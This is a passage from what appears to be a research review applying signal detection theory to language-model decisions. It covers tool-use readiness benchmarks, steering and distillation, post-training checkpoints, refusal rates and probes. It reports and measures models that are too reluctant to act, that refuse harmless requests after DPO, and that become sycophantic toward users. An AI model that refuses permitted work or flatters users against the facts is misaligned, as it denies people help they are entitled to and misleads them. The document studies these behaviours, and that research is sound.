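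For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of Yes answers at each score:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \Delta U) = \sigma\big(a(\Delta U - \tau)\big)$$

The slope $a$ measures sensitivity. The criterion is the crossing point $\tau$, the score at which the curve reaches 50%. With a slope of 0.5 and a crossing point of 0, a model would answer Yes to 73% of questions with a score of +2 and 27% of those with a score of −2. Moving the crossing point to 2 would lower these shares to 50% and 12%.

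On an ordinary benchmark, c measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two classes, and that midpoint depends on the cases in the benchmark. FLIPACT instead puts the boundary at a score of zero for every model.

### Results for 44 models

The researchers tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Among those tested without a reasoning mode, 21 had a well-determined crossing point. It was above zero for 18 of these, so those 18 answered Yes less often than the rule warrants.

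They then compared 18 models' results with four other benchmarks of when to act. Sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with d' at 0.67 to 0.70 on three of them, but at only 0.02 on the fourth, When2Tool. The crossing point predicted c much less well, with correlations near zero on two benchmarks, 0.19 on a third, and 0.51 on the remaining one, where the result depended on three unusual models. A common zero for the evidence therefore doesn't yet measure general readiness to act.

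The logistic curve also describes the answers poorly. These are the median shares of Yes answers for the 21 models:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of Yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. Models respond to whether a tool works in the right direction, and hardly at all to how much it helps. They accept a slight overshoot about as often as a helpful action. In nine of the 21 models, the share never reaches half at any score, so the crossing point for those models comes only from the fitted curve.

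The crossing point also depends on sensitivity. If one computes d' and c from the positive and negative scores, then across models

$$\tau \approx -0.09 + 3.22\,\frac{c}{d'}$$

The ratio $c/d'$ is the threshold's distance from the midpoint divided by the distance between the two classes. On FLIPACT's scale, the classes are 3.22 apart and the midpoint is at −0.09. A model with a c of 0.6 has a crossing point of about 1.8 if its d' is 1, and about 0.9 if its d' is 2. Training that only improves discrimination would therefore make a reluctant model look bolder even if c stayed the same, so evaluators should report c as well.

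### When "No" is only a favourite word

Reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", make it possible to measure how much of a model's caution is only a preference for the word "No". A preference of size $b$ for "No" raises the crossing point under the standard wording and lowers it under the reversed one:

$$\tau_{\text{standard}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = \tau_d - b$$

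Half the sum of the two crossing points gives the threshold on the evidence, $\tau_d$, and half the difference gives the bias toward answering "No", $b$. Under the standard wording, gemma-2-27b and GLM-4-32B look equally cautious, with crossing points of 2.50 and 2.56. Gemma is cautious about acting, since its $\tau_d$ is 2.80 and its $b$ is only −0.30. GLM has a $\tau_d$ of −0.86 and a $b$ of 3.42, so its apparent caution comes from a bias toward "No". Three Qwen3.5 models resemble GLM. JEV, a commercial model, returns a probability instead of an answer word, so this bias can't affect it. Its crossing point is 1.35, so it is also cautious about acting.

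*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found extreme preferences for Yes or No in current models. Average accuracy can hide such a preference when a model does very well on questions with one answer and very badly on questions with the other. The benchmark's baseline therefore uses the lower of the two accuracies.

Reversed questions need careful analysis. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) had five models classify English legal texts, first by choosing between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then by answering Yes or No. When asked whether the clause was valid, the models gave 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "Void". When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "No" means valid, all five answered "No" less often than they had chosen the equivalent option. Llama-3.1-8B,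 for example, chose the first option 2,915 times but gave the equivalent "No" only 1,390 times. Braun concludes that the models favour "No" whatever it means, but they rejected the proposed classification more often under both wordings, which is a shift in content and not a preference for a word.

### Steering

Activation steering adds a fixed vector, or direction, to a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. For *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, the researchers trained a probe to predict a model's own Yes and No answers on FLIPACT and used the probe's weights as the direction. They then steered five models on 600 examples from When2Call, the tool-use benchmark, where models choose among four replies:

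| Model | Tool calls, before and after | c, before and after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% to 60% | −0.18 to −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% to 50% | 0.10 to 0.01 | +0.5 points |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% to 29% | 0.78 to 0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% to 55% | 0.39 to −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| phi-4 | 57% to 59% | −0.30 to −0.33 | −3.8 points |

The stability of d' is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. For Qwen3.5-27B, random directions of the same size had as much effect as the steering direction, so the shift was not specific to that direction. The shift in phi-4 disappeared when the researchers chose the strength on half the examples and tested it on the rest. Of the 16 models, 11 became significantly more ready to act, but only four of them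 also passed all the controls.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, steered in the opposite direction because the six models they tested on When2Call called tools too readily. They found internal features that predicted calling or not calling. A model was undecided only when the features against calling were stronger than those for it. Steering to cancel this offset raised accuracy on cases that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss where a call was right. A criterion shift can produce this trade-off if the hit rate is near its ceiling. The offset is harder to interpret because its zero point, equal average activation of the two sets of features, is arbitrary, so Shi and colleagues compare offsets only within a model.

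Steering can also appear to damage discrimination. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a model that judges from photographs of earthquake damage whether a building is unsafe. Before steering, the model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others, for a c of 1.35 and a d' of 1.52. Adding a direction associated with fear raised the hits to 28, and the published figures imply 10 false alarms. c fell to −0.16 and d' to 1.03. The fall in d' is weak evidence of worse discrimination because the model made no false alarms before steering, so the original d' depends on the log-linear correction. A single false alarm before steering would also have reduced it to 1.03.

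Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering, can have a similar effect without any added direction. In Qwen3.5-27B, it lowered the FLIPACT crossing point from 2.67 to 1.57 and barely changed the slope, from 0.57 to 0.53. However, the crossing point hardly moved in Granite-3.3-8B and rose slightly in Qwen3-32B. In models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, reasoning mainly raised sensitivity.

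### Distilling the shift into the weights

Steering lasts only while someone applies it. To make the shift permanent, the researchers behind *Sensitivity or Criterion?* used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. They trained four models to match their own steered copies on half of FLIPACT, without showing them the correct answers, and tested them on the other half. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the correct answers by supervised fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three runs:

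| Model | | Slope | Crossing point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 0.47 | 2.33 | 60% |
| | Distilled | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| | Correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 0.75 | 1.88 | 65% |
| | Distilled | 0.73 | 0.86 | 70% |
| | Correct answers | 1.22 | 0.18 | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | Before | 0.36 | 2.17 | 59% |
| | Distilled | 0.35 | 0.30 | 61% |
| | Correct answers | 1.56 | −0.41 | 83% |
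| Mistral-Small-24B | Before | 0.59 | 3.47 | 59% |
| | Distilled | 0.42 | 0.19 | 62% |
| | Correct answers | 1.16 | 0.08 | 79% |

Distillation moved the crossing point toward acting in all four models, though the shift in gemma-3-12b was just short of statistical significance. Distilling from a copy steered in a random direction of the same size moved the crossing point by 0.2 at most. That control is weak because the chosen directions changed the balance between Yes and No 8 to 40 times as much as the random ones did. The researchers therefore also steered with eight random directions at strengths that changed this balance as much as the chosen directions did. Four did not move the crossing point, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question.

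No slope changed significantly after distillation, but this doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with no change or with a loss of more than half. An equivalence test checks whether a change is reliably smaller than a chosen limit. It put the change within ±0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, though 0.12 is a third of gemma-3-12b's original slope. The test was inconclusive for the other two models.

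Five of the other benchmarks provide better evidence, because the researchers could compute an AUC from the answer probabilities. The AUC changed by reliably less than 0.02 for all four models. For Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, which tests whether a model has enough information to solve a problem, the ordinary d' rose by 0.72 while the AUC fell by 0.01. The ROC curve there has a slope of 1.42 on the z scale, so moving the threshold alone changes d'.

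### Transfer to other benchmarks

The distilled models also became more ready to act on six benchmarks they had not trained on. The criterion c fell in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark the researchers could score, and in every run. The largest fall was 1.97, for Qwen3-8B on QuestBench. On When2Call, c fell by only 0.04 to 0.07.

Much of this could be a preference for the word "Yes", which means acting on four of the six benchmarks. When the researchers reversed the FLIPACT questions, most of the distilled shift changed direction, as it would if the models preferred the word. They also distilled Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b from copies whose only change was a higher logit for "Yes". On the four Yes/No benchmarks, these models moved at least as far as the others. On When2Call and the other benchmark without a "Yes" answer, distillation from the steered copy had the larger effect, but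 only by 0.03 to 0.07 in c. The evidence for a general readiness to act is therefore consistent but slight.

Even so, training Qwen3-8B to favour "Yes" also made it call tools more readily on these two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that RLHF and other training on binary preferences or rewards may shift readiness to act in the same way, but they did not test this.

### Why accuracy rose for some models and fell for others

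With equal variances, balanced accuracy depends on both measures:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} + c\right)\right]$$

For a given d', balanced accuracy is highest when c is zero. If d' is 1.5, lowering c from 0.7 to 0 raises balanced accuracy from 72% to 77%, and lowering c further to -0.7 brings it back to 72%.

The distilled models followed this pattern. Balanced accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points in the ten cases where a model started out reluctant to act. It fell in 12 of the 13 cases where a model started out too ready to act, usually by less than 5 points. The largest drop, almost 10 points, was for Mistral on When2Tool. Mistral already acted in nearly every case where it should, so a further push could add little besides false alarms.

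The same steering can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Always steering toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers chose the direction and strength using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark, only one combination got worse. On benchmarks with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to the logit of one answer worked about as well, which supports the view that steering mainly moves a threshold.

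### Training on correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, far more than distillation did. Slopes rose by about 0.5 to 1.2, so the models became better at distinguishing cases where a tool would help from cases where it wouldn't. Training on shuffled answers lowered accuracy, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gains.

Crossing points also moved close to zero, partly because sensitivity rose. If Qwen3-8B's d' had grown in proportion to its slope and c had stayed the same, the crossing point would have fallen from 2.33 to about 1. It fell to −0.02, so the criterion must have moved as well. The same calculation implies that the criterion also moved in the other three models.

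The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks. On those, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts. The models had apparently learned more about tools and physical situations, but little about when to act in general.

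## Comparing models before and after each training stage

Steering and distillation can move a model's criterion while hardly changing its sensitivity. To learn what ordinary post-training does, an evaluator needs checkpoints from before and after each stage. Many developers release only a pretrained and a final model, but the developers of OLMo, Tülu and Apertus also publish the ones in between. Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (November 2026) uses such checkpoints to track d' and c from the pretrained model to the final one.

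### Making two checkpoints comparable

A chat model normally receives its input in a template whose markers separate the user's turns from the model's. A pretrained model has not learned this template, but testing it with plain text and the final model with the template mixes the effect of training with that of the prompt. On one of Laubrock's tasks, the d' of OLMo 2 7B rose from −0.07 in the pretrained model to 0.28 in the final model when both received the same plain prompt. The final model scored 0.03 with the template, so using that score instead would have reduced the measured rise from 0.35 to 0.10.

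The order of the answer options can strongly affect a model's answers. The pretrained OLMo 2 labeled 89% of one set of texts as AI-written with one order and none with the other. Laubrock therefore gave every checkpoint the same plain prompt and averaged the results over both orders.

The task also needs known answers, because changes in hits and false alarms can't be measured without them. In Laubrock's task, the model judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The right answer is on record for each text, and the model is given the whole text, so it needs no facts from memory. A simple classifier can also check whether the texts contain enough information to tell the two kinds apart. One that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the hardest set of texts and separated human from AI texts almost perfectly in the other two sets.

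Matched prompts do not isolate the effect of a training stage, however, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how much the starting point matters. They used SFT on different mixtures of survey answers to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which ranged from siding with Republicans on every question to siding with Democrats on almost every one. A second round of SFT on an even mixture brought them close to neutral, while DPO on an even mixture left them near where they had started. A small change at the DPO stage may therefore mean that the model stayed close to DPO's reference model, not that preference data in general have little influence. Distinguishing these explanations requires training the same checkpoint in several ways, which published sequences rarely include.

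### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock tested six pretrained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on three collections of German texts. They contained 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and current models such as GPT-5.4 had written the AI texts. The evidence was the log-odds of the answer "AI" against "human", and d' came from the AUC. These are the values before and after all of post-training, with the same prompt:

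| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 to −0.72 | 0.48 to −0.34 | 0.01 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 to −0.81 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 1.64 to 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 to −0.80 | −0.36 to −1.01 | 0.55 to −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 to 0.28 | −0.14 to −0.45 | −0.12 to −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 to −0.70 | 0.07 to −0.07 | 0.43 to −0.04 |
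| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 to −0.05 | 0.60 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.39 |

On average, d' fell by 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Each model family counts as one observation in the interval, because three results from the same model are not independent. The last value in the table is doubtful, since that model put only about 30% of its probability on the two answer words.

Ten of the 18 d' values were negative before post-training and 13 were negative afterwards. Qwen3's d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments means that a random AI text had higher log-odds of "AI" than a random human text only 24% of the time, which a general reluctance to answer "AI" cannot cause.

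A negative d' could come from a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI in the chat messages. But the AI messages came from models instructed to sound like a private group chat, and the students who wrote the human messages used more long words and adjectives. The same cues can be right for textbook summaries and wrong for chats, so a negative d' on one collection does not mean that a model confuses human and AI writing in general.

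Labelled examples can partly correct the mistake. Putting 16 of them in the prompt reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 tests of pretrained and post-trained models on the chat messages. The post-trained model still had the lower d' in all five pairs that Laubrock compared. With the examples, Gemma 3 4B's d' on the chat messages was 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after it.

### How firm the decline is

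The average decline in discrimination depends less on the prompt's wording than the individual results do. Across three versions of the prompt, the average decline was 0.29, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.54, but discrimination declined with all three versions in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and collection. For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, it fell by 0.32 with the original question but rose by 0.18 when Laubrock paraphrased it. Testing a single model with a single prompt therefore gives poor evidence that training changed discrimination.

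The answers also varied much less than the log-odds. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A user would have noticed no loss of discrimination in those conditions, because the answers showed none to begin with. But d' also fell, by 0.45 to 0.95, in the three comparisons where the answers did vary at both checkpoints.

Larger models may not share the problem. In a pilot study with the chat messages, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the texts in the wrong order (AUC 0.20 to 0.34), while Claude Opus 4.6's ratings reached an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90. Nobody outside the project can rerun the authorship tests, because the German texts are confidential or under copyright.

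### The stage at which the answers changed

On the textbook summaries, d' fell at SFT and changed little afterwards. OLMo 2's d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT, and was −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after the final reinforcement learning. Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage. Most of the other declines followed the same pattern. On the newspaper segments, for example, the d' of OLMo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of OLMo 3, fell from 0.60 to −0.28 at SFT.

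OLMo 3 Instruct is also the exception. Its d' on the chat messages fell from −0.05 before post-training to −0.09 after SFT and −0.30 after DPO, so most of the decline came at the preference stage. Apertus showed no clear change at any stage on the newspaper segments.

These figures don't show that DPO left discrimination unchanged. The interval for OLMo 2's total change on the textbook summaries extends 0.2 in either direction. If the interval for the DPO step alone is similar, the measured rise of 0.04 is compatible with a true gain or loss of about 0.2.

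In OLMo 2, nearly all of the improvement in recalling information from the prompt also came during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, out of 400 cases, the model failed 194 before post-training, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the end. These are error counts, so they don't separate sensitivity from bias.

### Testing the theory with a stated base rate

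Telling these models how common AI texts are mainly moved their criterion, c. Laubrock did this with a sentence that put the share at 20%, 50% or 80%. Between the lowest and highest share, c moved by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had this problem, c moved reliably every time and d' only three times. Swapping the answer options moved d' by 0.16, about as much as changing the stated share did.

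The changes in d' had no consistent direction, so they largely cancel when averaged over models. But a change of 0.15 between two checkpoints of a single model is no larger than an irrelevant prompt change can produce.

The same sentence also shows how strongly a model uses what it has been told. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds of an AI text from 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer would therefore add the same amount to the log-odds of every text:

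$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

The pretrained models added only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After post-training, five of the six added 3.67 to 10.93 nats, so they went from using the base rate too little to using it too much. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed. The wording also mattered. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 nats when the AI share came first in the sentence and by 5.61 nats when the human share came first.

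Part of the increase is a change of scale. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 nats before post-training and 0.61 to 2.89 afterwards. When the sentence named the human share first, the shift in OLMo 2 grew from 1.35 to 4.37 nats but stayed about the same relative to this spread (2.5 standard deviations before, 2.4 after), so the stated share gained no weight compared with the texts. With the same wording, the shift in Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations.

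Multiplying all log-odds by the same positive factor leaves the AUC unchanged, just as tripling all reward margins leaves reward accuracy unchanged. But a factor above 1 makes the model more confident in its wrong answers. If the log-odds favour a wrong answer over the right one by 1.5 nats, the wrong answer has a probability of 82%, and tripling the log-odds raises this to 99%.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces such sharpening through the Tülu 3 checkpoints, whose probabilities became more extreme at every stage. By one measure, the share of confident errors reached 3.83% after the final stage, 37% more than after DPO and nearly 14 times the share before post-training. The paper attributes these errors to reward optimization. But a wider scale alone could produce the same rise, and it would also make correct answers more confident. A count of confident errors is therefore not evidence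 of worse discrimination.

### Negated statements

Post-training also improved the models' judgments of negated statements. Laubrock showed the models 748 pairs of these statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each was true. The statements are public, so others can repeat the test. With 748 pairs, the highest possible d' is 4.54.

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | Final |
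|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The pretrained OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with a c of 2.6 and 3.0, respectively. Apertus also ranked the statements in the wrong order, as a model would if it matched cities to countries and ignored the word "not". SFT corrected both models, and the later stages brought no further improvement. The low values for the pretrained Gemma models are less certain, because these models put at most about a third of their probability on "True" and "False".

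Two of the pretrained models had no problem with negation to fix, and OLMo 3 Think got slightly worse at it. For ordinary statements about diverse facts, post-training changed little in most models (OLMo 2 went from 1.79 to 1.84). What the models knew probably limited their performance on those statements, whereas with negation several models had the information but did not use it in their answers.

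Post-training changed a third judgment, whether a hotel review was genuine, but did not consistently improve it. The pretrained models tended to label positive reviews as genuine and negative ones as fake. Post-training largely removed this tendency in all but one model. However, d' stayed low, between 0 and 0.86, and the final models labeled 83% to 92% of the reviews as genuine.

### Where in the network the change lies

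Laubrock found that the early layers carried the change from SFT, although the upper layers have to pass it on. If SFT only changed how a model words its answers, one would expect the change to lie in the last layers. Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d' of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the pretrained model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

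The hybrids are imperfect evidence because both Apertus hybrids fall outside the range of the two original checkpoints. Hybrids judging the truth of ordinary statements stayed within or close to that range. But the original models did well on those statements, and small disturbances can more easily reorder the texts when a model judges near chance, as on the textbook summaries.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal states at selected words with those of another checkpoint, which shows where in the prompt the change acts. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the text's words had almost no effect in either model, but swapping those at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. The SFT version of Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the pretrained model's states, and the pretrained version fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the SFT model's.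 By that depth, the change lay in how the model used the text to answer the question.

In the lower layers, the results depend on the model and the task. For authorship, the states at the text accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. For negated statements, OLMo 2 changed at the statement itself. The SFT model's states there transferred 82% of the repair to the pretrained model at layer 12, while in Apertus they never transferred more than 23%. SFT can therefore change how a model represents a statement as well as how it reads the answer out. These experiments do not isolate any effect of preference training, because they compared pretrained with SFT checkpoints, except for two Gemma models whose final versions combine all stages.

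### Training data and the direction of the change

The two judgments may have gone in opposite directions because of what the training data contained. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, he trained the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 of these conversations and added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts. The labels were correct, random or based on a stereotype, in which the more formal texts counted as AI-written. Each version ran three times, and the average d' was:

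| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved discrimination on three kinds of text but reversed it on the fourth, chat messages. Practice with the format does not explain this, because adding training on a different yes-or-no judgment of the same texts left d' between −0.19 and 0.04. The models had learned what distinguishes AI from human news, and some of those differences are reversed in chat messages. A classifier fitted to the news texts using the original model also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the trained models' answers.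 An evaluator could therefore have reported either a large gain or a loss in discrimination, depending on whether they tested only news or only chats.

The experiment shows that a small share of the training data can set the direction of a judgment. It doesn't explain the original decline, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone left OLMo 2 close to its starting point, whereas the official SFT checkpoint scored about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Preference data could presumably have a similar effect if they contained such judgments, but nothing suggests that the preference data for these models did. Laubrock's finding that the preference stage changed little is therefore mainly evidence about abilities that preference training does not target.

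### Refusals before and after DPO

Preference training often targets refusal. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained models to refuse harmful requests in many languages and published both error rates before training, after SFT and after DPO. They turned harmful requests into templates with gaps, then filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms, so the harmful and harmless versions share most of their wording. They built the DPO pairs from the SFT model's own responses.

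Counting every harmful request that drew no unsafe answer as refused, their figures for requests based on HarmBench give:

| Starting model | d' before, after SFT, after DPO | c before, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 2.53, 2.99, 3.73 | 0.00, −0.39, −0.33 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.73, 2.98, 3.78 | −0.63, −0.39, −0.34 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 2.72, 2.29, 2.74 | 0.57, −0.57, −0.52 |
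| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.69, 3.20, 3.67 | 0.35, −0.52, −0.22 |

SFT made three of the four models much more likely to refuse and had mixed effects on d'. DPO then raised d' in all four by about 0.5 to 0.8 and moved c much less, except in Llama. When training started from the pretrained Apertus 8B, DPO raised d' from 2.94 to 3.60 and left c at −0.37. The DPO stage looks like training B in the opening example, because refusals of harmless requests fell every time while unsafe answers stayed rare.

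It is less clear how far this gain extends to other requests. OR-Bench, which comes from another source, tests for false refusals using requests that look harmful but are meant to be harmless. Olmo refused 26% of them after SFT and 50% after DPO. If these refusals serve as the false alarms, Olmo's d' falls from 2.35 to 1.90, and the gain for Apertus 8B Instruct shrinks from 0.74 to 0.11. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests to be truly harmful, but that is too few to explain the 23-point rise in refusals. DPO may have taught the models to separate the two kinds of filled template, and only part of that skill may carry over to other requests.

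The labels and the amount of training add further doubt. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, so some apparent false alarms were reasonable refusals. The DPO model also had more training than the SFT model it started from, and more SFT might have produced some of the same gain.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found little change after SFT in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models, which had gone through all later stages. Rates of unsafe answers and of needless refusals were very similar. If both rates stay the same, so do d' and c. The researchers were surprised by this and warn against assuming it holds for other model families. The result need not conflict with the gains from DPO on filled templates, because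 that training specifically targeted the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

### Values and agreement with the user

How much preference training changes a model's opinions depends on how much the chosen and rejected responses differ. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion through SFT and three kinds of preference training. SFT set the stances quickly. One dataset of real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points in Llama 3 3B, mostly within the first tenth of training. Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less, though some shifts were not negligible. On climate change, for example, support rose by 20 points under RLHF and by 27 under SimPO.

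This is probably because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite stances, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points if the chosen responses were supportive. RLHF still hardly changed it, which they attribute to the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Because a stance has no correct answer, these shifts can show a change in tendency but not in discrimination.

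SFT can also pass on the effects of another model's preference training, so a change at this stage is not always independent of preferences. The chatbot conversations came from GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human preferences, and Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutral answers to how that model tends to respond.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the clearest case of a change at the preference stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final reinforcement learning stage. DPO on pairs that always preferred a large model's response to a small one's produced more sycophancy than DPO on pairs that GPT had judged. Researchers disagree about how much preference data are to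 blame, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows.

Signal detection theory needs the rates at which a model accepts both correct and wrong suggestions, but a rate of sycophantic agreement covers only the wrong ones. Suppose a model accepts 80% of users' correct suggestions and 20% of their wrong ones, and after DPO it accepts 40% of the wrong ones. If it now also accepts 92% of the correct ones, d' stays at about 1.7 and c falls from 0 to −0.58, so the model has only become more agreeable. If it still accepts 80% of the correct ones, d' has fallen to 1.1, and the model has become worse at telling good suggestions from bad. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) can distinguish these cases. It puts the same multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model lines, including the SFT and DPO stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, once without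 a suggestion and then with the user naming either the right option or a wrong one.

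## What internal states reveal about discrimination and readout

A chat model that starts to comply with harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but not refuse. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, because even a fall in d' could mean either that the model lost the information or that it stopped using it in its answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can test whether the information is still there.

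### What a probe can show

At each layer, the model represents every token of the prompt by a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and token, and $w$ and $b$ are weights fitted to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. An evaluator can treat the score as the evidence in signal detection theory and so compute its AUC and d' on new requests.

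A high d' means that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. A probe can often recover the length of a request from the same activations, although length has little to do with whether the model should refuse. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* did this with the pretrained model Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of several items in the prompt belonged to a given name. Shifting the activations toward the answer that a probe had decoded corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The decoded direction can therefore affect the answer, but the unmodified model may not rely on it.

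Even if a probe is right where the model is wrong, the information may still have reached the model's output. The same paper gives a counterexample with two possible answers. The first answer always has a logit of 0. The second has a logit of −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The model always gives the first answer, so a probe could be right on every error. But the first answer leads by 2 in one case and by 1 in the other, so the logits separate the cases perfectly and only the threshold is wrong. An evaluator should therefore compare the probe with the AUC of the model's own answer scores. In a similar comparison on 193 of Pythia's errors, a classifier trained on internal states found the right answer in 14% of cases and one trained on the logits in 18%. There were only 20 training examples per class, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

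### Frozen and refitted probes

An evaluator can track a distinction through training by fitting a probe to the original model and applying it unchanged to every later checkpoint (a frozen probe), or by fitting the probe again at each checkpoint (a refitted probe).

Suppose the mean activations of two classes lie two standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction, and training rotates the line between them by 60 degrees. The frozen probe's d' falls from 2 to 2 × cos 60°, or 1, while a refitted probe's d' is still 2 because the information has moved without getting weaker. A drop in a frozen probe's d' can therefore mean that information moved or that it was lost, and the probe also misses new information in other directions. A refitted probe finds information in any direction, but later layers may still depend on the original direction.

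Real models show both effects. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which is not preference training. A refitted probe's accuracy fell to 0.792. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes dropped to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and correcting for rotation recovered about half of the drift.

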